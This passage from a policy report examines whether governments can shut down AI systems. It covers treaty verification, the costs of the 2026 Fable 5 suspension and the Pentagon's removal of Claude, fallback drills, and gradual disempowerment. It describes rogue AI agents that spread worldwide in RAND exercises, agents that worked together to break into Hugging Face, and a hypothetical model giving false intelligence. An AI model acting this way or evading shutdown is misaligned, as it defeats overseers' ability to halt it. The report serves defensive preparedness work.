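2. Members move the chips into registered data centres, where inspectors count them and cameras watch between visits.
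3. Inspectors confirm that the chips are off or are doing only permitted work.
4. Intelligence agencies and whistleblowers look for sites that nobody declared.

A complete halt is much easier to verify than a partial one. Under a partial halt, a chip doing permitted medical research may look like one doing forbidden training, and there is no working prototype of a tool built into the hardware or software that can tell them apart. However, countries would lose far more by agreeing to a complete halt.

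Small errors in the chip count also matter. If the world had the equivalent of ten million H100s and inspectors accounted for 99% of them, the missing 1% would be the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, enough to reach the FRONTIER Act's threshold in about a month. Checking electricity use would have a good chance of revealing them if they were all in one place, but neither check is enough alone.

A moratorium on making new chips would be simpler to verify because a few dozen advanced factories make them, and rival states could confirm a closure from satellite images and electricity use. But existing chips would keep running, so a moratorium could slow future development but not stop a system that is already dangerous.

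*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) proposes that states deter each other from building destabilising AI through threats of sabotage instead of a treaty. This needs no inspectors, but a government could mistake an ordinary data centre for a forbidden project, and the country it attacked might respond with force.

Most treaty proposals assume that frontier AI will keep needing enormous computing power. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which considers agreements modelled on nuclear inspections and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, calls this its key assumption. Later evidence has weakened that assumption. In December 2026 Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had dominated recent gains in capability. Computing power still matters, but as algorithms improve, treaty members would have to keep lowering the computing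 threshold or restrict research as well.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* lists surveillance of researchers' computers as one option for restricting research, and acknowledges that such measures would greatly expand international authority over AI. The leading members of a body strong enough to halt dangerous AI everywhere could also use it to hold back competitors. And if a nuclear power broke the treaty, the other members would have few safe ways to make it comply.

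Countries without frontier developers would also want something in return. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promised states that gave up nuclear weapons access to civilian nuclear technology. An AI treaty could similarly guarantee members access to frontier models unless an agreed trigger occurred, which would protect them from another sudden cut-off like the one in June. The United States would have to give up some of its freedom to cut off allies by letter.

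## What it costs to switch off AI that a country depends on

A government with the legal power, evidence and technical means to stop an AI system may still decide that doing so would cause too much harm. The harm depends less on how much people use the system than on what they can use instead. An office that drafts every letter with an AI model faces little disruption if another model can take over within the hour, while a hospital that uses AI for only one task a day may face serious disruption if nobody on duty can do that task.

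Dependence is the loss people suffer when a system stops, after they have turned to the best available substitute:

loss = (normal output − output with the substitute) × days stopped + cost of switching

The size of this loss varies with the scale of the shutdown, because a wider shutdown removes more of the substitutes. It also varies with the notice people get. Suppose an office completes 100 cases a day with its usual model. It could complete 90 with an older model from the same company, which takes a day to set up, or 80 with a competitor's model, which takes 30 days. Without AI it completes 40. Over 90 days it would normally complete 9,000 cases, and on these invented figures it would lose the following, leaving out the cost of the switch itself:

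| What stops | Cases lost with no notice | Cases lost if the substitute is ready in advance |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 950 | 900 |
| All of one company's models | 3,000 | 1,800 |
| All AI | 5,400 | 5,400 |

Advance notice helps most when all of one company's models stop, because a substitute exists but takes time to install. If all AI stops, notice helps only if the office uses the time to hire and train people.

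Few organisations could fill in such a table for themselves. Monique Bhargava, a technology lawyer interviewed in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, says that large companies don't always know when a supplier has turned on AI functions in its software. They may find out that they depend on those functions only when something stops working.

### What the June suspension cost customers

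The June 2026 order gave Fable 5 customers a few hours and no transition period. Legion LegalTech, which sued over the order, called the model "integral to building and operating its platform", according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). Thubron reports in *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* that the company claimed each day without Fable reduced its chances of survival.

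Legion may have planned a product around Fable before the launch. But few customers can have depended on Fable, because it had been public for only three days and Anthropic's older models were still online.

Later spending data suggest the same. The payments company Ramp analysed the transactions of 70,000 American companies and found that Fable's share of their spending on Anthropic's tools levelled off at 11%. 24tv.ua's *Користувачі масово відмовляються від найкращих продуктів Anthropic на користь дешевих аналогів* reports that companies were keeping Fable for their hardest tasks and giving routine work to cheaper models, including older Anthropic ones and open Chinese ones. Price explains much of this, but a company that already uses other models for routine work has less to lose when Fable is switched off.

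The loss was probably greater for people doing the hardest work. CEPA argues that the order hurt cyber defenders, who repeatedly find a flaw, fix it and test the repair. The law firm Steptoe warns that the order might also force global firms to base staff access to AI tools on citizenship instead of job.

### What outages show

Accidental failures are useful evidence because nobody chooses them to suit an argument. The table sets the June suspension beside five failures from 2025.

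| Interruption | How long it lasted | What people lost |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 10 June 2025 | More than 10 hours, for some requests | The chatbot and products built on OpenAI's models |
| South Korean government data centre, 26 September 2025 | Weeks to months | 709 government systems, including postal banking and digital identity |
| Amazon Web Services, 20 October 2025 | About 15 hours | Banking, payment and messaging apps, and some British government websites |
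| Microsoft Azure, 29 October 2025 | About 8 hours | Office software, games and airline check-in |
| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | About 3 hours, with full recovery after nearly 6 | ChatGPT, Claude, X and many other sites |
| Fable 5, 12 June 2026 | About 19 days | One model, while its predecessors kept running |

Fable's interruption was the longest of any commercial service in this list, but it probably did much less harm per day than the Amazon failure because Fable's users had something else to use. Duration alone is therefore a poor measure of harm.

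Rival services can also fail together. Cloudflare carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, so when it failed, people who paid for both ChatGPT and Claude as a precaution could lose both. A legislature can also depend on a company it may need to regulate. The Azure failure apparently disabled electronic voting in the Scottish Parliament, which suspended business and postponed votes on a land reform bill.

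The South Korean failure was much worse. Batteries caught fire at a state data centre in Daejeon, and 647 systems went down by the government's first count, which it later raised to 709. Two weeks after the fire, the government had restored fewer than half of the 709. People had to visit government offices for documents they normally got online. The fire also destroyed 858 terabytes of civil servants' files, which were on a shared drive with no outside backup.

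That was a failure of ordinary computing, so it isn't direct evidence about AI, but it shows that losing data can extend a disruption from hours to months. An order to stop an AI model should be easier to recover from, because the company keeps the weights and records.

But an order is harder for customers to plan around than an outage, because engineers try to end an outage as fast as they can, while customers of a banned model don't know when it will return. If moving to another supplier costs a company ten days' income, it should wait out a stop of five days but move at once if the stop will last two months. When the order has no end date, the company has to guess whether to wait or move.

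### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. By early 2026 these were the only AI models on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Anthropic then refused to drop its ban on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous weapons.

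The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes two contradictory warnings that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic on 24 February. If Anthropic did not give way, he would label it a supply chain risk and exclude it from defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The second threat would have made little sense if the Pentagon could easily have replaced Claude.

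| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 February | President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase them out |
| 28 February | The United States and Israel attacked Iran |
| Early March | The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and gave its units 180 days to remove Claude |
| 8 April | A federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation |
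| 27 August | A California court ruled a parallel designation unlawful |
| 10 September | A Pentagon official put the move of classified work at about 90% complete |
| 25 September | The Washington court upheld the designation by two votes to one |
| 5 October | The Pentagon announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products |

Civilian agencies acted within days. The government's personnel office blocked Claude at once, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The health department announced that it was disabling Claude and told staff on 2 March to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which a department would ideally do before switching anything off. The agency responsible for nuclear weapons told its teams to pause any agency-funded work that used Anthropic's AI, so some projects stopped instead of changing tools.

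The Pentagon took 220 days from the president's order to phase out Anthropic's tools, more than five weeks longer than the six months allowed. In mid-March, its chief AI officer expected it to take over a month just to begin replacing the tools in use against Iran (Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026)).

The software company Palantir had to rebuild parts of the military's Maven Smart System as well as change the model, according to Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), because the system used prompts and automated workflows that people had built with Anthropic's coding tool. Palantir operates the system, which supplies intelligence analysis and helps select targets. Developers would also lose agents they had made to search large amounts of data, and some staff went back to querying data by hand in Excel.

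A replacement system also needs security approval before it can run on a classified network. One contractor's chief executive estimated that approval could take 12 to 18 months, but this proved too pessimistic for the department as a whole.

Officials expected that some parts of the military would not find a replacement in time. The Pentagon's chief information officer could exempt critical work where "no viable alternative exists". Outside contractors had to certify that they no longer used Anthropic's products in defence work. A contracts lawyer quoted in Newsmax's *Pentagon Opens Door to Anthropic Use Beyond 6-Month Phaseout* (2026) expected many contractors to ask for waivers, partly because they would struggle to check their software for open-source code from Anthropic. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency kept access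 to Mythos under a limited waiver.

Accounts conflict over whether the Pentagon had removed Claude from Maven. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, claimed on 10 September that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago" (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). But several people told the BBC that Claude was still part of Maven, and that the department had used Claude in operations against Iran as late as the week before the October announcement (MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*). Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had reason to present the move as a success. The BBC's sources included former officials and contractors, who may have known only part of the system.

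The 220 days are more an upper limit than a measure of how long the work required. Some staff deliberately delayed because they were busy using Claude or expected the two sides to settle. One federal agency's chief information officer planned to slow the phase-out for that reason. The president had also allowed six months, so the phase-out didn't test how fast the Pentagon could move in an emergency.

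Even so, if officials had discovered in March that Claude was secretly giving false intelligence, they would have had to fight without it or keep using it while they built a replacement. The California court found that Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a model once it is running on military systems, so the company could not have made that choice for them.

### How the courts weighed the military's need

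The two courts applied different laws. The California judge found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, which violated the First Amendment. She also held that the law Hegseth used in that case covers sabotage by an adversary and so did not apply to Anthropic. The appeals court in Washington interpreted a broader procurement law. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted training a model to refuse certain tasks as "manipulating" it, whatever the company's motive.

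Both sides of the Washington case could point to the military's dependence on AI. In April, the court refused to suspend the designation. It weighed "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against judges managing how the military obtains "vital AI technology during an active military conflict", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The judges treated AI's importance in wartime as a reason not to interfere, although the order they left in place removed the AI that the military was using.

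The majority also accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" instead of reviewing Claude's uses one system at a time, which would have been slow, expensive and uncertain. That is a sensible reason for a blanket ban, but staff still had to find each use before they could remove it.

The ruling covers Defense Department work and does not bar Anthropic from working with the rest of the government (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), thinks the full court will probably agree to hear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured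 the government in three major cases since 2018.

### A month without AI in a hospital group

The same method can estimate what a hospital group would lose if all its AI stopped without warning. The figures below are assumptions chosen to show how the calculation works. In this example, the group receives the same amount of work each day, and its staff can take over a fixed share of what AI used to do.

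| Task | Items a day | Share done with AI | Share of the AI's work that staff could resume | Items left undone each day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing up visits | 5,000 | 80% | 75% | 1,000 |
| Preparing insurance claims | 4,000 | 90% | 25% | 2,700 |
| First reading of scans | 1,000 | 50% | 80% | 100 |

AI handles 3,600 of the 4,000 claims. When it is switched off, staff can take over a quarter of those, or 900, so 2,700 go undone. Suppose also that once the AI returns, the group can process 20% more than each day's new work.

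| Task | Backlog after 1 day | After 7 days | After 30 days | Time to clear the 30-day backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing up visits | 1,000 | 7,000 | 30,000 | 30 days |
| Preparing insurance claims | 2,700 | 18,900 | 81,000 | 101 days |
| First reading of scans | 100 | 700 | 3,000 | 15 days |

A one-day shutdown would leave the group with a minor backlog that it could clear within a week. During a 30-day shutdown, it would send out only about a third of its usual claims. At $300 per claim, $24.3 million in payments would be late, and the group might have trouble paying wages. The disruption would last more than three months after the AI came back.

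The backlog of scans is the smallest but the most dangerous. If one in 100 of the delayed scans showed a condition that needed treatment within the month, 30 patients would be at risk. Doctors would reduce that number by reading the most urgent scans first, but they can't always tell which scans are urgent before reading them.

These results depend heavily on how many of the AI's scans staff could take over. If they could take over only 60% instead of 80%, the backlog would double to 6,000. A hospital can guess at this share but would need a drill to measure it. The share may also fall during the stop, because people can work overtime for a week more easily than for a month.

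A narrower order would do much less damage. If the group could move to another company's model at full capacity after seven days, the backlog would peak at 18,900 claims and take about 24 days to clear.

A tax agency could calculate its loss in the same way, but unlike a hospital, it can postpone deadlines. The loss would depend on the season, since a shutdown in the weeks before a filing deadline would build up a backlog far faster than one in a quiet month. If the AI checked refund claims for fraud, the agency would have to choose between paying claims unchecked and making honest people wait.

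### Whether competitors make switching easy

The Pentagon's experience partly supports the argument that a country with several AI suppliers does not depend on any of them. Michael called it a mistake to have relied on one model, and told reporters that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. He was defending his own decision, and in March a contractor had complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. But competing models had improved in the meantime, and the military eventually replaced Claude during a war.

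Switching to another supplier works well when an order covers one model or one company, the task is routine, and the customer can redirect requests without changing much else. It works less well when people have built other tools around a model. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home could match four hours on government systems. The official blamed the models less than the government's platform, which could not run agents or connect to an inbox.

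Competitors may also lack the chips to take on a stopped company's customers. Suppose one company serves 40% of demand, and its rivals serve the other 60% with their computers 85% busy. Their spare capacity equals about 11% of total demand, so they could take on roughly a quarter of the displaced work. They would have to ration that capacity, and hospitals might have to bid against advertisers for it.

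An AI model is hardest to replace when the reason for switching it off also applies to its substitutes. In June, Anthropic found in tests that several other models could produce the results that had worried the government. Lau and colleagues report that White House officials at first wanted Anthropic to guarantee that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of its frontier models. Security experts doubted that anyone could meet that demand. If officials had enforced it, customers could also have lost the models they had switched to.

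A good substitute can also defeat the purpose of a shutdown. If users move from a dangerous model to another with the same fault, the shutdown causes them little disruption and protects nobody. Officials who want the shutdown to work have to restrict the second model too, and each added restriction leaves people with fewer alternatives.

### Investment, markets and public revenue

Stopping one model would barely affect the national economy, but a long halt to all frontier AI would have a larger effect, because much of today's investment assumes that demand for AI will keep growing. By Bloomberg's count, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending by late October 2026. The total covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some unrelated items.

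Fortune's figures for capital spending by the first four of those companies add up to as much as $740 billion in 2026, compared with about $410 billion in 2025. The increase of $330 billion equals about 1% of America's roughly $32 trillion economy. The effect on growth is smaller, because the companies import many of their chips and build some data centres abroad. Still, third-quarter growth reached an annual rate of 4.3% after an upward revision, which Axios attributed partly to investment in AI. Spending adds to growth only when it increases, so this contribution would disappear even if the companies kept spending at the 2026 rate.

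An AI company would still owe money under its existing contracts if a government halted its models. Anthropic has disclosed about $895 billion in future commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, which equals about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. If a government stopped all of Anthropic's models for many months, some of the loss would probably fall on the cloud companies and lenders that expected those payments.

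Narrower actions have not deterred investors. Anthropic says its exclusion from defence work cost it billions of dollars in lost business, yet its stock market listing on 19 November raised $81.3 billion, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. This is weak evidence about a general halt, because investors worried about one AI company could not then move their money to another that was still operating. In June, Rozenshtein thought the government had its own reason to settle quickly, since a long ban on one frontier model might shake confidence in the whole American industry.

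If technology shares fell, many people who own none directly would lose money. At the end of 2025, seven technology companies made up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. If their shares fell by 30% and no others moved, the index and the pension funds that track it would lose about 10%.

Governments would lose revenue too. California relies heavily on income tax from capital gains and from employees paid in shares, and its revenue from those sources fell by more than half after the dot-com crash of 2000. So a state could face a budget shortfall just as its hospitals and agencies needed money to replace the AI they had lost.

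These financial losses and the loss of services do not always occur together. If a government stopped every running model for a week, hospitals would suffer at once, but companies would probably keep building data centres. If it instead banned training more powerful models, hospitals could keep the AI they already had, while investors would lose much of their reason to build.

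## Fallbacks, drills and tests of control

Much of the harm from a shutdown occurs because people start looking for a substitute only when the order arrives, as the US health department did with Claude in March. They could do most of that work earlier.

### What has to be ready before an order

An organisation that relies on AI needs six things in place, and it can test each of them without waiting for an emergency.

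| What to prepare | What it should include | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of AI uses | Each task, the model behind it, the model's host, and how long the task can wait | Block one model and see whether anything fails that was not on the list |
| Replacement system | Another model, older software or a paper process, already approved and connected | Give it real work for a day |
| Staff | Enough people who have recently done the task without AI | Take AI away from one team for a shift |
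| Contracts | The right to leave, take the data and get help with moving | Export the data and load it elsewhere |
| Contacts | A person on duty at each provider who has the authority to halt the system | Call at 3 a.m. without warning |
| Restart conditions | What the company must fix, who checks it, and which users return first | Restart a test copy and check its records |

The inventory matters most, because nobody can plan a replacement for a system they don't know they use. US federal agencies publish yearly lists of their AI uses, though the Pentagon doesn't have to list its individual uses. A list made for shutdowns also has to name the underlying model, because an agency that switches to another brand of transcription software running on the same model has no fallback if that model is shut down.

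A shutdown order that covers more AI systems leaves fewer substitutes, so an agency should prepare one for each scale of shutdown: an older model from the same company if a single model is switched off, a competitor's model if all of that company's models are, and people to do the work if all AI is.

TechTarget reports that some companies already ask AI vendors for contract terms that let them stop a misbehaving product. To carry on working afterwards, a customer also needs a right to exit the contract and an alternative to switch to. Restart is the most neglected item, and none of the forty instruments Perez surveyed covers it fully.

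### What banks and their suppliers already have to do

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial companies since January 2025. It requires them to plan for losing a technology supplier, and it is broad enough to cover a hosted AI model.

Under the text on EUR-Lex, each company must keep a register of its technology contracts that marks the ones supporting critical functions. It must test the systems behind those functions every year. Contracts supporting those functions must include a transition period in which the supplier keeps working while the company moves elsewhere. The company also needs exit plans that identify alternatives and are "sufficiently tested", according to the copy of the act on Springlex (2022).

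The transition period would help little in a shutdown, because it assumes that the supplier is still permitted to provide the service. An order could exempt essential users for a few weeks if the danger allowed it. Otherwise, a bank would need its replacement running before the order came.

European authorities also oversee the most important suppliers directly. Banco de España's *Supervision of critical ICT third-party providers* describes how they used the registers to designate 19 critical providers in November 2025. The list included Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but no specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. As a last resort, national supervisors can make banks suspend using a critical supplier's service. This power could be a useful model for AI, since a government can give such an order to local customers even when the developer is abroad.

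Britain's rules on critical third parties, in force since January 2025, put more of the work on the supplier. The Treasury designates companies whose failure could threaten the financial system. They must test whether they could keep services running through a severe disruption, rehearse their incident plans with a sample of customers, and prepare for an orderly end to the service. Banks must separately decide how long each important service could be down before the harm became intolerable, and show they can restore it within that time. Hospitals and ministries could set the same kind of limit for tasks that depend on AI.

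### What supervisors have found

In February 2025 the European Central Bank (ECB) reported that 82% of the critical functions that large euro-area banks had outsourced to outside companies were difficult or impossible to move to another supplier. Of those, 95% were also difficult or impossible to bring back in-house. About 78% of the outsourced critical functions were therefore hard or impossible to move either way. The shares appear to be weighted by spending, so a few large contracts may dominate them.

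In 2024 the ECB found that more than 10% of banks' contracts for critical functions broke the rules, and that 60% of those had not been audited for three years. In March 2026 some banks were still behind on renegotiating contracts and planning for disruption (Tuominen 2026, *Upgrading banks' capacity to deal with digital risks*). Meanwhile, cloud services grew from about 4% of banks' technology budgets in 2021 to 17% in 2025.

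Supplier failures are common. Financial companies in the EU reported 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESAs issue first report on DORA major ICT related incidents* (2026). The EU's three financial supervisory authorities, the ESAs (2026), traced almost a third of these, roughly 1,100, to failures at other companies.

DORA's most demanding test requires the most important banks to have ethical hackers attack their live systems at least once every three years. The test is unlikely to show whether a bank could do without a supplier, because a bank can keep every hacker out and still have no replacement for its AI model. The first cycle of tests has begun, and Tuominen reports that the ECB has notified more than 80 banking groups.

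None of these findings is specific to AI. But banks had two years' notice of DORA and have supervisors who check on them, so a ministry that has never had to write an exit plan is probably less prepared than a bank.

### How nuclear plants rehearse

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long required nuclear plants to hold a full emergency exercise with state and local authorities every two years. Federal evaluators watch, and the operator has to correct the weaknesses they find. Scenarios change over an eight-year cycle so that staff don't keep rehearsing the same accident.

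The exercises have pass marks. Staff must be able to recognise and declare an emergency within 15 minutes of the first clear signs, and notify state and local governments within another 15. The commission tracks how often they get these decisions right and on time, and inspects a plant more closely if it scores below 90%. If the emergency plans for the surrounding area are inadequate and nobody fixes them within four months, the commission decides whether the reactor must shut down.

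AI regulators could copy that last rule. A developer that repeatedly failed to halt a model in time during drills could lose permission to supply hospitals or power companies until it passed. The two-year interval would be too long, though, because an AI developer may replace its main model several times in that period, while a reactor changes little.

### Exercises in which officials faced an AI emergency

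RAND ran its two-hour exercise about rogue AI agents four times in 2025. Its 50 players took the roles of the president's senior security advisers. In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and had spread worldwide.

In all four runs, players questioned whether the United States could shut down such systems on a wide scale. They didn't know which ones were most vulnerable or how much damage unplugging them would do. They wanted a way to work with manufacturers to stop selected systems, and backups for essential services. In one run, players pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the telephone and internet networks, so officials would need a separate way to communicate.

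Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former officials, so the results are better evidence of which tools are missing than of how a real administration would perform. RAND plans to repeat the scenario with some of the missing tools added, which should help show which are worth paying for. It has since run ten exercises with 119 participants on a pandemic caused by an AI-generated virus.

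Serving officials took a larger part in the European exercises. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model that the players' own government had funded, for large-scale cyberattacks. Then a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, and the government lost its influence over FlowGPT's developer.

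The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating whether they were in one. They had no assessment of which public systems were most exposed, and they had to rely on the developer's account of the risk. Acting against FlowGPT also meant admitting that the government had backed a dangerous product. Ministers in countries that now fund national AI companies could face the same problem.

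Other exercises have mostly been about cyberattacks. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists two that the US cybersecurity agency held with companies and foreign partners. In the first, a four-hour exercise in June 2024, more than 50 experts practised sharing information about an incident that the agency did not disclose, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). SC Media's *Lawmakers simulate AI-backed cyberattack* reports that members of two House committees and their staff have rehearsed AI-backed attacks on ports, railways and airports during a Taiwan crisis. OpenAI also confirmed that its teams work through emergency scenarios, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*.

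These were all discussions, which can reveal that nobody knows whom to call, but testing whether the switch works requires switching off a real system.

### Drills that stop something

The British amendment, set out in Sobel's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), would require data centres to hold "regular emergency exercises" to check that operators can safely receive and carry out a shutdown order. It also proposes secure channels for sending the order. An operator that failed to comply would commit an offence. MPs debated the clause on 16 June (Hansard, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). By late August the bill itself had reached committee stage in the House of Lords (UK Parliament, *Running list of all amendments in Grand Committee*, 2026).

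The clause doesn't define "regular", although ministers could do so in regulations. A larger gap is that it covers only data centres. An operator could halt its servers successfully in every drill even if the hospitals that use them had never practised working without them.

AI agents need their own drill. *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*, from Homeland Security News Wire, proposes a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation tells its agents to stop and then checks that they can no longer reach any system. The drill should test agents in teams, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face worked together, and tests of single agents might have missed what they did. Agents should get no access until they pass.

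A combined drill could take one morning. An official sends a mock order through the secure channel, and the developer withdraws the model from a few volunteer customers. Outside testers try to reach the model through every reseller while those customers use their fallbacks. The developer then restores the service in stages. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) recommends reviewing emergencies without assigning blame, so that the people closest to the failure describe it honestly. The same should apply to drills.

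### Four measures of control

A government that claims it can switch AI off should be able to support the claim with figures. Four would cover most of what matters:

- **Time from order to halt.** The clock should stop when outside test requests fail, because a company may announce a halt before every server has stopped.
- **Share of running copies reached.** This is the number of copies stopped divided by the number that were running.
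- **Time to restore essential services.** Each service needs a minimum level, set in advance, that counts as restored.
- **Share of public services with a tested fallback.** Only AI-dependent services whose fallback has passed a drill in the past year should count.

The second is the hardest to measure, because officials may not know how many copies exist. They can estimate the total from two separate lists. Suppose the developer lists 90 places where a model runs, cloud billing records show 80, and 72 appear on both. The developer's list contains 72 of the 80 places in the billing records, or 90%. If it also contains 90% of all the places, there are about 100 in total. The two lists together name 98, which leaves about two still to find. This method works only if the lists are independent, and it would miss stolen copies, which would be on neither list.

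Most of these figures are missing for the June 2026 shutdown, the best-documented case so far:

| Measure | What is known about June 2026 | What nobody has published |
|---|---|---|
| Time from order to halt | About 4 hours 40 minutes, from the letter at 5:21 p.m. to about 10 p.m. | An outside test of when the last request failed |
| Share of running copies reached | Anthropic withdrew both models from all users | A count of copies, including any that Anthropic still ran internally |
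| Time to restore essential services | Fable returned after about 19 days, and older models stayed online | Which essential services lost a model, and how soon they recovered |
| Share of public services with a tested fallback | Nothing | Any figure at all |

Customers could switch to an older Claude model the same evening, so the 19 days are a poor measure of how long any of them were stuck.

Good scores could also hide a serious problem. Even if 95% of public services had a tested fallback, the ambulance dispatch system might not, so a government should publish the results for critical services separately. The four measures also leave out people whom the order was never meant to affect, which in June meant every American user.

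### The cost of staying ready

Preparation is expensive. The technology lawyer Monique Bhargava told TechTarget that even building shutdown functions into AI systems is "costly and burdensome", and customers would also have to pay for second suppliers and staff training. A fallback goes out of date, because any update to the model or the software around it can break the replacement.

This is a stronger reason to run frequent, cheap tests than to give up on fallbacks. Suppose an office pays $180,000 a year to keep a second supplier ready and $20,000 for each test, and a working fallback would save it $5 million in a long shutdown. Suppose also that each month there is a 10% chance that some change breaks the fallback, and that the office finds and fixes any fault at each test.

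| Tests a year | Yearly cost | Average chance that the fallback works | Yearly shutdown risk above which it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200,000 | 57% | 7% |
| 4 | $260,000 | 86% | 6% |
| 12 | $420,000 | 95% | 9% |

On these invented figures, testing every three months is the best value, but even that is not worthwhile if the office thinks a long shutdown is very unlikely. The case for testing is stronger when ordinary outages are included, since they are much more common and the same fallback covers them. An office can also cut the cost of testing by sending 5% of its daily work to the second supplier, so that it notices a fault within days. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) goes further and treats resilience as a core part of a competitive national AI strategy.

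Keeping staff who can do the work without any AI is harder to justify, because they cost money every year and an order to stop all AI may never come. A government could keep such staff in a few services where delay kills people or leaves them without money for food, such as emergency calls, urgent scans and benefit payments, and accept backlogs elsewhere.

Separate drills can also miss a shortage of capacity at a shared supplier. If 50 hospitals each choose the same second supplier and test it on different days, all 50 will pass, even if the supplier can serve only ten at once. DORA already allows several financial companies to test a shared supplier's security together. Hospitals would need to test their fallbacks together too, all on the same day.

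## How political control could weaken over time

A government that passes every drill this year could, in ten or twenty years, be afraid to stop AI or no longer answer to the voters who want it stopped. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known account of how this might happen. It argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state even if no AI system ever tried to take over, because those institutions would need people less.

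### Why a state needs its citizens

Elections are only one reason that governments pay attention to their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues separate explicit control, such as voting and consumer choice, from the influence people have because institutions run on their work and thinking. In a state, that influence comes through three channels:

- A government that lives on workers' taxes has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and employed.
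- An army or police force consists of people who can refuse an order to fire on a crowd.
- Officials, judges and juries apply the law, so they can soften a bad rule, delay it or tell a newspaper about it.

AI could weaken all three. Dean Ball, in *These Parchment Barriers*, describes states that project force without soldiers, draw their revenue from data centres and automate much of the bureaucracy. Ball, who runs a team at OpenAI that studies the concentration of power, fears that rulers would then no longer need to bargain with the public.

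The full argument has six steps, and most of the later ones are predictions.

| Step | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well | Observed, though unevenly between countries |
| 2. They do so partly because they depend on people's work and thinking | Supported by history, but hard to separate from the effect of elections and laws |
| 3. As AI replaces that work, people lose influence | Replacement has begun in some jobs, but the loss of influence is a prediction |
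| 4. Where institutions already reward harmful behaviour, AI pursues those rewards more effectively | Mostly a prediction |
| 5. Losing influence in one domain weakens people in the others | Familiar from money in politics, but a prediction for AI |
| 6. People can no longer reverse the process | A prediction |

For the second step, the closest comparison is with rentier states, which live mainly on oil or another resource and so need little from their citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses this comparison to argue that governments should tax AI use now, before they lose their reason to look after people who no longer work. It overstates the case by claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is not true of Saudi Arabia. The Gulf monarchies spend heavily on their citizens but give them little say in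 government. Norway was already a settled democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and it remained one. Strong institutions can therefore survive oil wealth, though Norway also kept taxing its workers.

### How losses could spread

People can normally use one kind of influence to make up for the loss of another. If a company mistreats its workers, they can strike, voters can demand a law, and journalists can embarrass the owners. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI could weaken all these remedies at the same time.

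Political control over AI could weaken without anyone breaking a law or planning to take power. If AI-run freight companies came to supply a fifth of a country's tax revenue, the finance ministry would have a strong reason to protect them. Drivers could not strike, because the companies would employ hardly any. Voters could still object, but many would get their news from AI systems, perhaps built by companies with the same interests. The minister's own AI adviser might also rate any restriction as too costly.

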